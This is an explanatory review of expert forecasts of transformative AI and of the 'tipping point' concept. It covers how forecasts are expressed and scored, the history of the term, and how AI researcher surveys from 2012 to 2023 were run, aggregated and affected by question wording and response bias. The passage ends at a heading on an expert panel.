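# Expert forecasts of transformative AI and the idea of a tipping point in popular books

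## What AI forecasts predict and what a tipping point is

Forecasts of transformative AI predict when artificial intelligence will change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. AI researchers make these forecasts in surveys, professional forecasters in tournaments and on prediction websites, and company executives in interviews. Writers of popular books have made them too, sometimes decades ahead, and many of those books describe the arrival of powerful AI as a tipping point, a moment after which change continues by itself. To check such a claim, a reader has to know which event the author's date refers to and which change is supposed to continue by itself.

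### Four events that can have four dates

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Language models drafted most of this review from the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked and revised the drafts. Forecasters who need a measurable definition often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Both definitions depend on AI's effects on the economy and people's lives, so a highly capable system that never left the laboratory would not qualify.

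Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of cognitive work, but more detailed definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the abilities of a well-educated adult as their standard, divided them into ten areas such as memory and reasoning, and scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Under a scheme like theirs, progress toward AGI is a matter of degree, so a forecaster has to specify which score counts as AGI.

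Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave median years of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although one would expect nearly the same date for both because an occupation consists of tasks.

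Even careful writers can use these terms loosely. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. In their second chapter, they describe it as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar that they take from an older survey. They also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, but the definition above requires only that somebody could build the machines.

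The events can also come in different orders. An AI that automated only scientific research might transform society even if it couldn't do other work, such as nursing, in which case transformative AI would come before AGI. The reverse is just as possible, because a company could use AGI internally for years before the effects showed up in wages or output. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the capability exists, people put it to use, and society measurably changes. American factories adopted electric motors two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Software spreads faster than motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the gap for AI may be much shorter. But as long as there is a gap, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

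### A forecast is a curve

A careful forecaster gives the probability that an event will have happened by each of several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050, rather than naming a single year. These probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and climbs. Forecasters usually summarize the curve with three points. For example, someone writing at the end of 2026 might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50 percent by the end of 2045 and 90 percent by the end of 2100. The last 10 percent covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

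The median year is 2045, the year by which this forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of having arrived. If the probability rises evenly between the stated points, it climbs by about 2.7 percentage points a year up to 2045 and by about 0.7 points a year afterwards, so the forecaster sees less than a 3 percent chance that AGI arrives during 2045 itself. The median is therefore not a prediction that AGI will arrive that year, and arrival in 2035 or 2070 would also be consistent with the forecast.

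The distance between the 10 and 90 percent points matters as much as the median. Another forecaster with the same median might put the 10 percent point at 2040 and the 90 percent point at 2050, and would be claiming to know much more about the future. An official who must have safety rules ready before AGI arrives may care most about the 10 percent year, and the two forecasters differ on that year by a decade.

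A median year can also move just because time passes without AGI. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster with the wide curve must remove the 10 percent assigned to the years through 2030 and rescale the remaining 90 percent. The new median is the year when the old curve reaches 10 percent plus half of the remaining 90, or 55 percent, which is about 2052. That is seven years later than the old median, though the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2030.

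A group's forecast also depends on how its members' answers are combined. If three people give median years of 2030, 2045 and 2100, the median of their answers is 2045 and the mean is 2058. Averaging their probabilities for each year can produce a third date.

Grading a forecast has to wait for resolution, the decision, under rules set beforehand, on whether the event has happened. The usual grade is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

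Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 100 percent to sound decisive gives a worse expected score of 0.30.

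The formula can't yet be applied to AGI forecasts because none have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, since it leaves experts with no track record on AGI itself. Experts can only be scored on nearer-term questions with clear answers, and skill at those is only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast a date decades away.

### Neighbourhoods, shoes and ice sheets

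The phrase "tipping point" comes from American housing. In *Metropolitan Segregation*, an article in Scientific American (1957), the political scientist Morton Grodzins wrote that white residents would put up with a few Black neighbours but began to leave once the Black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a critical level. He called this level the "tip point" and thought it varied between neighbourhoods. Property dealers who stood to profit from overcrowding already talked among themselves of "tipping a building".

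In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) proposed a mechanism for neighbourhood tipping. He gave each resident a personal limit on how mixed a neighbourhood could be before that resident moved out. When a few newcomers arrive, only the least tolerant residents leave. Their departure makes the neighbourhood more mixed, which drives out the next least tolerant. This continues until even people who would have been content with the original mixture have left. If most people can tolerate a 20 percent minority, the neighbourhood will still tend to tip at a quite different figure, because the tipping point depends on how the limits are distributed rather than on the typical limit.

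Beliefs can also cause tipping, because residents who expect a neighbourhood to tip may leave early and so help to tip it. Schelling cites a neighbourhood of about 700 houses where the sale of the third house to a Black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. Roughly three years later, the Black share had passed half.

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell (2000) brought the phrase to a mass audience in *The Tipping Point*. Gladwell compared the spread of ideas, trends and behaviours to epidemics, and defined the tipping point as the moment when one of them "crosses a threshold, tips, and spreads like wildfire". The environmental news site Grist quotes Gladwell's recollection of first hearing the phrase and thinking "what if everything has a tipping point?" The book opens with Hush Puppies, a nearly dead brand of suede shoe that became fashionable in downtown Manhattan. According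 to *Situationism*, The New Republic's review of the book, annual sales rose from 30,000 to 1.8 million between 1994 and 1996. Gladwell puts the tipping point between late 1994 and early 1995, when sales turned, but those dates don't show how many people had to wear the shoes before the fashion could spread without any further push.

Economists disagree about whether American neighbourhoods tipped. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) used data from 1970 to 2000 to look for a separate break in each city. It found that white population growth dropped sharply once the minority share passed a point somewhere between 5 and 20 percent. This was the first statistically defensible estimate of the threshold, half a century after neighbourhood change gave the phrase "tipping point" its meaning. Easterly (2009), in *The Tipping Point*, a column that shares its title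 with Gladwell's book, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Schelling's model implies that mixed neighbourhoods are unstable and segregated ones stable, but Easterly found as much white flight from all-white neighbourhoods as from mixed ones, and found white people moving into segregated non-white areas. Pooling cities with different thresholds would blur many sharp breaks into one smooth slope, which may explain part of the disagreement.

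Climate scientists took up the phrase a few years after Gladwell's book. Van der Hel and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points and Climate Change*, report that the climatologist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber tried several expressions, including "switch-and-choke points", before a BBC reporter picked up "tipping point" in 2004. Most of the research papers came after the public warnings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, now defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) quote that definition while arguing against the term in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*.

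By this time the phrase had two senses. In the strict sense, a tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change sets off a large, self-sustaining one. Schelling's neighbourhoods have one, at least in theory. In the loose sense, it is the moment when a technology becomes common or a change becomes noticeable. Van der Hel and colleagues found that journalists in 2005 were already using the phrase to mean simply "big change". A market analyst may well call it a tipping point when dishwashers reach half of all homes, even though reaching half need not set off any larger change.

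Scientists do not always use the term "tipping point" more strictly than popular books do. Kopp and colleagues point out that the loss of an ice sheet feeds on itself and cannot be undone, yet is slow by human standards. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature. It shrinks in proportion to warming, with no sign of a threshold, and most specialists no longer consider it a tipping point, though it still appears as one in reviews.

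### A crowd of a hundred

An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows the strict sense most clearly. A hundred people are standing in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins once there is one rioter, and the person with threshold 2 joins once there are two. Each new rioter brings the total to the next person's threshold, until all hundred are rioting.

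If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

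In general, let F(n) be the number of people whose thresholds are n or lower. If n people are rioting now, F(n) will be rioting a moment later, and the process stops at the first n for which F(n) = n. If thresholds run from 0 to 99 without a gap, F(n) is n + 1 until the whole crowd has joined, so the riot keeps growing until then. If nobody has a threshold of 1, F(1) = 1, and the process stops with one person rioting.

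The stalled crowd has a tipping point in the strict sense, and adding one outsider who riots regardless of the others is enough to reach it. With two people now rioting, both people with threshold 2 join. That makes four rioters, so the people with thresholds 3 and 4 follow, and the riot grows until everyone in the square is rioting. If people stay for the same reason that they joined, the riot continues after the outsider leaves, because each of the hundred can still see 99 others rioting.

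Granovetter's model is so sensitive to small changes in the crowd partly because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the model with a little randomness in individual behaviour and found that outcomes became less sensitive to such changes, and so easier to predict. Someone who usually waits for two rioters will occasionally join after one, which is enough to keep the riot spreading when nobody has a threshold of one.

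### Why an exponential curve has no tipping point

Writers on AI often point instead to a curve that runs nearly flat for years and then shoots upwards. Usually the curve is an exponential, which means the quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. Its formula is x(t) = x₀ × e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting amount and r is the constant growth rate. Because r is constant, no point on the curve marks a change in how the quantity grows.

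The bend in an exponential curve comes from the choice of axes. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 1,024 after ten years. On a chart of those ten years, the line stays near the bottom until about year 7, when it reaches an eighth of the chart's height, and then seems to take off. If the chart is extended to year 20, when the value is 1,048,576, the first ten years look flat and the line seems to take off at about year 17. The apparent take-off always comes about three years before the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the line is straight.

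A small push also has a different effect here. If the doubling quantity starts at 1.01 instead of 1, it will always be 1 percent larger than it would have been, and it will reach every later level about five days sooner. In Granovetter's square, a similarly small change made the difference between one rioter and a hundred.

An exponential trend may still push something else past a threshold. If the cost of running an AI system falls by a steady percentage each year, it will eventually drop below the wage of a person who does the same work, and employers might then switch in a rush. This threshold lies in the employers' decision and does not appear in the cost curve. Some authors expect AI that improves AI to make the growth rate itself rise. That kind of growth follows a different equation and needs a separate argument.

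### Three questions for any claimed tipping point

A claim about a tipping point has to state the threshold as a quantity and a value, such as two rioters in the square or a minority share of 5 to 20 percent in an American city. A year is not a threshold, and neither is a benchmark for planners. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their assumptions if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. That may be a sensible benchmark, but they do not claim that passing 50 percent would trigger any further change. The estimated range for a threshold may also be very wide. Kopp and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.4 to 8.0 °C of warming for the collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north, and in some climate models the same emissions produce a collapse in one run and none in the next.

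A tipping point requires feedback that drives the change once it has started. In the square, each person who joins brings the crowd closer to the size at which the next person will join. For AI, the feedback usually proposed is in research, where AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Feedback alone is not enough, since exponential growth also involves feedback but has no tipping point. Something must also hold the system in place below the threshold and fail above it.

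A change that passes a tipping point may not reverse when its cause is removed. The rioters stayed after the outsider went home, and Card and colleagues expect that undoing the shift in housing demand that began a neighbourhood's tipping will typically not bring back the old mixture. Climate researchers call this hysteresis. *Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World*, a study of simple climate models, describes how feedback can produce sudden shifts at a threshold, but two different stable states under the same conditions only when the feedback is very strong. With weaker feedback, a system can change a great deal at a threshold and change back when the pressure eases. An author who writes that AI will carry society past a point of no return is therefore claiming both that the change will be large and sudden and that it will be irreversible, and evidence for the first claim does not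 support the second.

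## Surveys of AI researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys that asked AI researchers when powerful AI would arrive, the earliest from 1972. Many were small, and they asked different groups about different events. Five surveys between 2012 and 2023 are large enough to be worth comparing, and three of those used almost the same questions.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

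The philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI or conferences on AGI, all of which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. 170 people (31 percent) replied, with response rates ranging from 10 percent in the Greek association to 65 percent among the AGI conference-goers.

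The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Later surveys defined HLMI more strictly, which makes it much harder to reach. The median years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for the 50 percent year was 2081, later than the median because respondents could not name a year in the past but could name years up to 5000.

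The median of 2040 depends a good deal on who replied. AGI conference attendees gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The medians also exclude respondents who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50 percent year and 28, about one in six, for the 90 percent year.

Some people refused on principle to answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email. Three then answered, and two of them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median. This slightly eases the worry about missing sceptics, but the other 25 still did not answer.

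A vote at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference shows how much forecasts can depend on who is asked and what they are asked. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent said never and 41 percent said in more than 50 years. Opinion may have shifted in the six years between this vote and Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the size of any shift is unknown because the audience and event also differed.

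### Repeating the survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, has led the surveys that come closest to a repeated measurement. In May and June 2016, Grace's team surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them replied. The survey used the strict definition of HLMI. The team asked respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what anyone would adopt. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2061. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered about FAOL instead, and their combined forecast gave it a 50 percent chance by 2138.

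Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in late 2019, with a follow-up in March 2020 to fix a technical error. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and received 524 replies, a rate of 20 percent, of which 296 were usable for the forecasts. Their definition required machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers. The 2016 question was about machines beating people at every task, which should take longer. Either researchers had come to expect slightly slower progress in those three years, or they paid little attention to the definition.

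Zhang and colleagues also asked the 352 people from 2016 the original question again. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Among these 49, the 50 percent year moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant. Even so, it is a reason not to read too much into a stable average, since the same people may move their forecasts by more than a decade while a fresh sample of the field gives almost the old date.

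AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 questions with few changes. It went to a random half of the authors from the 2021 conferences and drew 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. For the next survey, in October 2023, the team added four publication venues, collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least one question. The journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025.

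| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (easier definition) | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 (easier definition) | not reported |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 figure for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2138 in one place and 2136 in another. The two-year difference does not affect the comparison.

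In *FAQ*, a post from the end of October 2025 about the survey's methods, Grace (2025) mentions a fourth survey carried out in 2024 and promises results soon. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to another survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result doesn't show when they expect HLMI. The 2023 survey remains the latest in the AI Impacts series with a published forecast of when HLMI will arrive.

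### From 1,714 answers to one year

The 2047 date from the 2023 survey was calculated in three steps. Respondents were not asked to agree on it, and few are likely to have written down that year themselves.

The team used HLMI answers from 1,714 people, each of whom gave three estimates. About half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The rest estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

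The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. Its cumulative probability starts at zero and climbs towards 100 percent, along a curve set by two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. A computer searched for the values that minimised the sum of the squared gaps in probability between the curve and the three points.

Finally, the team averaged the heights of all the curves at each year. The reported year is the one in which this average curve crosses 50 percent.

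Suppose that only two people had replied, Ana and Ben. Ana expects a 10 percent chance of HLMI after 3 years, 50 percent after 10 and 90 percent after 23. Ben puts the chance at 3 percent within 10 years, 11 percent within 20 and 31 percent within 40. A gamma curve with k = 2 fits both of them closely, and for that shape the formula is short:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the number of years after the survey and F(t) is the chance that HLMI has arrived by then. Ana's θ is about 6.0 and Ben's is about 35.8.

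| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 11% | 48% |
| 40 | 99% | 31% | 65% |

The average curve crosses 50 percent after about 22 years. Ben's curve reaches 50 percent only after 60 years, based on extending it well beyond his last answer. Averaging Ana's 10 years and Ben's 60 would have given 35. The survey's method gives an earlier date because Ana is almost sure of HLMI by year 22, so her probability makes up most of the average at that point.

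If a third person, Cleo, gives the same answers as Ben, the average curve crosses 50 percent after about 35 years. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean gives Ben and Cleo's shared curve, which crosses 50 percent after 60 years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) reanalyses the 2023 survey to see how much such choices matter in the real data. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, and some of the fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90 percent chance of the event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, and separately tried a different measure of error. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

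The choice between mean and median made a larger difference. For every event that Adamczewski checked, the median curve began below the mean curve and later rose above it, so its probability was concentrated in fewer years. The mean has a long tail because it includes people who think the event is centuries away or impossible. Adamczewski's rerun of the original method for FAOL doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Simply averaging the years that people name doesn't work either, because the survey records "never" as 100 million years. Among people asked when the probability of FAOL would reach 50 percent, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away and the median was 70.

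Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better, and the evidence doesn't favour either method. The choice of method affects the early and late ends of the forecast more than the middle. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their 2019 forecast reached 50 percent probability close to 2060 whichever way they averaged.

Any single curve also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's version, which pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. The narrow band around the curve in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how widely the answers varied. It would shrink with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much.

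### The thirteen-year drop

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the forecast year was 2060. By the next survey, about fourteen months later, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

The larger sample did not cause the drop. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58 percent of the 2023 respondents, and the date by which they gave HLMI a 50 percent chance differed from the other respondents' date by about three months. The questions did not change either. Grace and colleagues also compared the two surveys using only people who had named years for fixed probabilities, and the difference was far too large to be explained by chance.

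AI researchers changed their forecasts between the two surveys, and the timing suggests that events in that period influenced them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI followed, and governments began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues mention these events as background, but their survey cannot separate the effects. The revised date would deserve more trust than the old one if researchers had learned something from the new systems about how hard the remaining problems were, rather than mostly been influenced by public opinion.

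Their forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than their forecast for HLMI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the expected date came forward by one year. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so there was less room for a large change.

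Two other forecasts moved later in the 2022 survey and then earlier in 2023. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in 2022, and by 2027 in 2023. The 50 percent year for FAOL went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. The 10 percent year alone would suggest that researchers were more cautious about HLMI in 2023 than in 2016.

The surveys do not support the old suspicion, mentioned by Müller and Bostrom, that experts always place human-level AI about 25 years ahead. The median in Müller and Bostrom's own survey was about 27 years away, and the 2023 result was 24 years, but the 2016 figure was 45 years and the 2022 figure about 37.

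### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it. Since occupations are made up of the tasks that HLMI covers, such a long gap is very hard to defend as a forecast.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the wording must be affecting the answers. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They may picture "every task" as a list of separate exercises, but think of a surgeon's whole working day, including emergencies and difficult colleagues, when they read "surgeon".

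The questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Without that instruction, respondents might allow for wars or economic collapse and give a later date for FAOL, though this seems unlikely to account for a gap of seven decades. The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering about FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Many chose one close to their own, and computer and mathematical work was the most common category. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question.

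The survey contains a third estimate. Researchers reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Projecting the same rate forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This check is crude because human-level performance in one area may not mean much for the others, but it gives some reason to regard the FAOL date as the outlier.

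The date 2116 is also far from what a typical researcher believes. Adamczewski plotted the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 from each respondent's curve, and found one large group near zero and another near 100 percent. The 50 percent year for the whole sample falls between these groups, and few people in either would accept it.

Later work rarely mentions this conflict. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. To stop authors from picking the number that suits them, Adamczewski suggests giving the two sets of answers equal weight and reporting one forecast, which reaches 50 percent in 2073. This forecast reflects the disagreement, but equal weighting is also a choice. If the order of the questions distorted the FAOL answers, those distorted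 answers still make up half of the pooled forecast.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey team randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The format alone moved the HLMI forecast by 17 years. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50 percent point around 2040, 17 years after the survey, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it around 2057, 34 years after the survey.

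The individual answers show the same pattern. The median respondent said 20 years when asked how long it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50 percent, but only 30 percent when asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. When asked what year the job of retail salesperson would have an even chance of being automated, about 85 percent of respondents said 2043 or earlier. The survey asked others for the chance by 2043, and their median answer was 50 percent, so many of them expected automation to take longer.

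Question wording also had an effect in 2016 and 2022, always in the same direction. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that timelines were 57 percent shorter when respondents named years for fixed probabilities than when they gave probabilities for fixed years, after allowing for differences between respondents. One possible reason is that the questions give hints. A person who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as a reasonable range and avoid giving any of them a very high probability. Someone asked for the year when the probability reaches 90 percent has no such range, and may not consider years much beyond a working lifetime.

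The AI Impacts surveys give each question format to about half of the respondents and average all the resulting curves. Changes over time are fairly reliable because each survey mixes the formats in the same way. The fall in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 is therefore not a product of the wording. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 2022. But the forecast date for HLMI depends on the mix of formats. If all respondents had received the fixed-probability questions, it would have been about 2040.

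A far more extreme case comes from a 2023 study of existential risk, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and gave their own answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered the ordinary question. A drop from 5 percent to 1 in 20 million would be six orders of magnitude.

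Grace and colleagues cite this result as a possible problem for their own survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, depending on the question. Grace doubts that the effect applies to the survey. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest, even though they were more likely to have seen examples of tiny probabilities. Both points are fair, but nobody has reported testing the lightning example on AI researchers. The experiment also concerned very small probabilities, where most people have little sense of scale, so it does not imply that a date such as 2047 could be wrong by a factor of a million. It does show that a group of educated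 people can give a confident-looking median when its members have no settled estimate.

### Who answered

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent. People who believe that powerful AI is close might have been more willing to take part, which would make the forecast date earlier.

The team tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they took part, so the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone and sent reminders. A response rate of 15 percent is ordinary for a mailing of this size, and Grace contrasts it with a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response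 rate of 4 percent.

Of the people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey, 95 percent reached the end, compared with 73 percent in 2022. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it. Another 492 people, about 15 percent of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could have seen no more than the first three pages.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to reply than average. The team found no significant link between most of these traits and the expected date of HLMI. The exception was that respondents who had taken their first degree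 in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a sample with its full share of them would probably have given an earlier date, rather than the later one expected if hype had skewed the results.

Low participation from industry is a bigger problem than it appears from these figures. Researchers at the leading companies see systems before the public does, so a survey that includes too few of them may miss information that isn't in the published literature, even if the industry researchers who did reply gave answers much like those of academics.

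Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample. Only 7.6 percent of those asked said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year only from 50 percent to about 46. Grace reports a related check on the extinction questions, where people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. This is good evidence about the extinction answers, but it does not test the forecast dates.

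None of this shows what the 85 percent who did not respond believe. If their average estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 were 30 percent, the figure for the whole field would be 33 percent instead of 50. Matching the two groups on citations and employers makes such a difference less likely but does not rule it out. For the 2024 survey, Grace added a link where people could say why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve did, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently, which would be a stronger test than any so far.

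### Knowing AI and knowing the future

Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would rely on people whose job is not forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that experts in many subjects have predicted poorly and that the answers to their own survey vary so widely that most of them must be wrong. Seniority does not seem to bring researchers closer to agreement, as neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the expected date of HLMI.

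Averaging many forecasts partly cancels individual errors, because some people guess too early and others too late. This is the usual defence of relying on a crowd, but averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares. Wording effects are shared errors, because a question format that pushes answers later does so for the whole group. Going from 738 respondents to 2,778 made the average more precise but did not change the 17-year difference between formats.

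When HLMI arrives also depends on factors that AI researchers do not study, including how much money investors will provide and whether governments will restrict development. Asking respondents to assume that science continues without disruption removes some of these factors from the question, but the resulting forecasts are for a world that may be less disrupted than the real one. Researchers should have an advantage in forecasting technical progress, and the accuracy of their forecasts for nearer milestones is a partial test of whether they do.

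Grace claims less for the surveys than people who quote them tend to. She argues that governments have to act on some view of the future, and that the guesses of several thousand informed people are likely to be better than the unstated guess of the official in charge. The answers can also refute claims about what experts think. The 2023 results, for example, show that AI researchers disagree about whether HLMI is near or far away. Müller and Bostrom were similarly modest about their survey, which they meant as a measure of opinion and not as a well-founded prediction, although Bostrom later used it in a book about superintelligence.

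## Expert panels and professional forecasters

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey of AI researchers, so it can show that the average forecast has changed but not whose forecast changed. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI in 2035, half expect it in 2075, and nobody changes their mind. If the 2035 group makes up 50 percent of the first sample and 60 percent of the next, the mean year falls from 2055 to 2051. A panel, which asks the same people the same questions more than once, would record no change. People can also change their minds while the average stays the same, as may have happened with the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues followed up from 2016.

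Panelists who keep answering also build up a track record. Once enough short-term questions have resolved, researchers can check whether the most accurate panelists expect AGI earlier or later than the rest. But some panelists drop out, and those who stay spend far more time on forecasts than their colleagues do and may become less typical of their field.

### Who is on the LEAP panel

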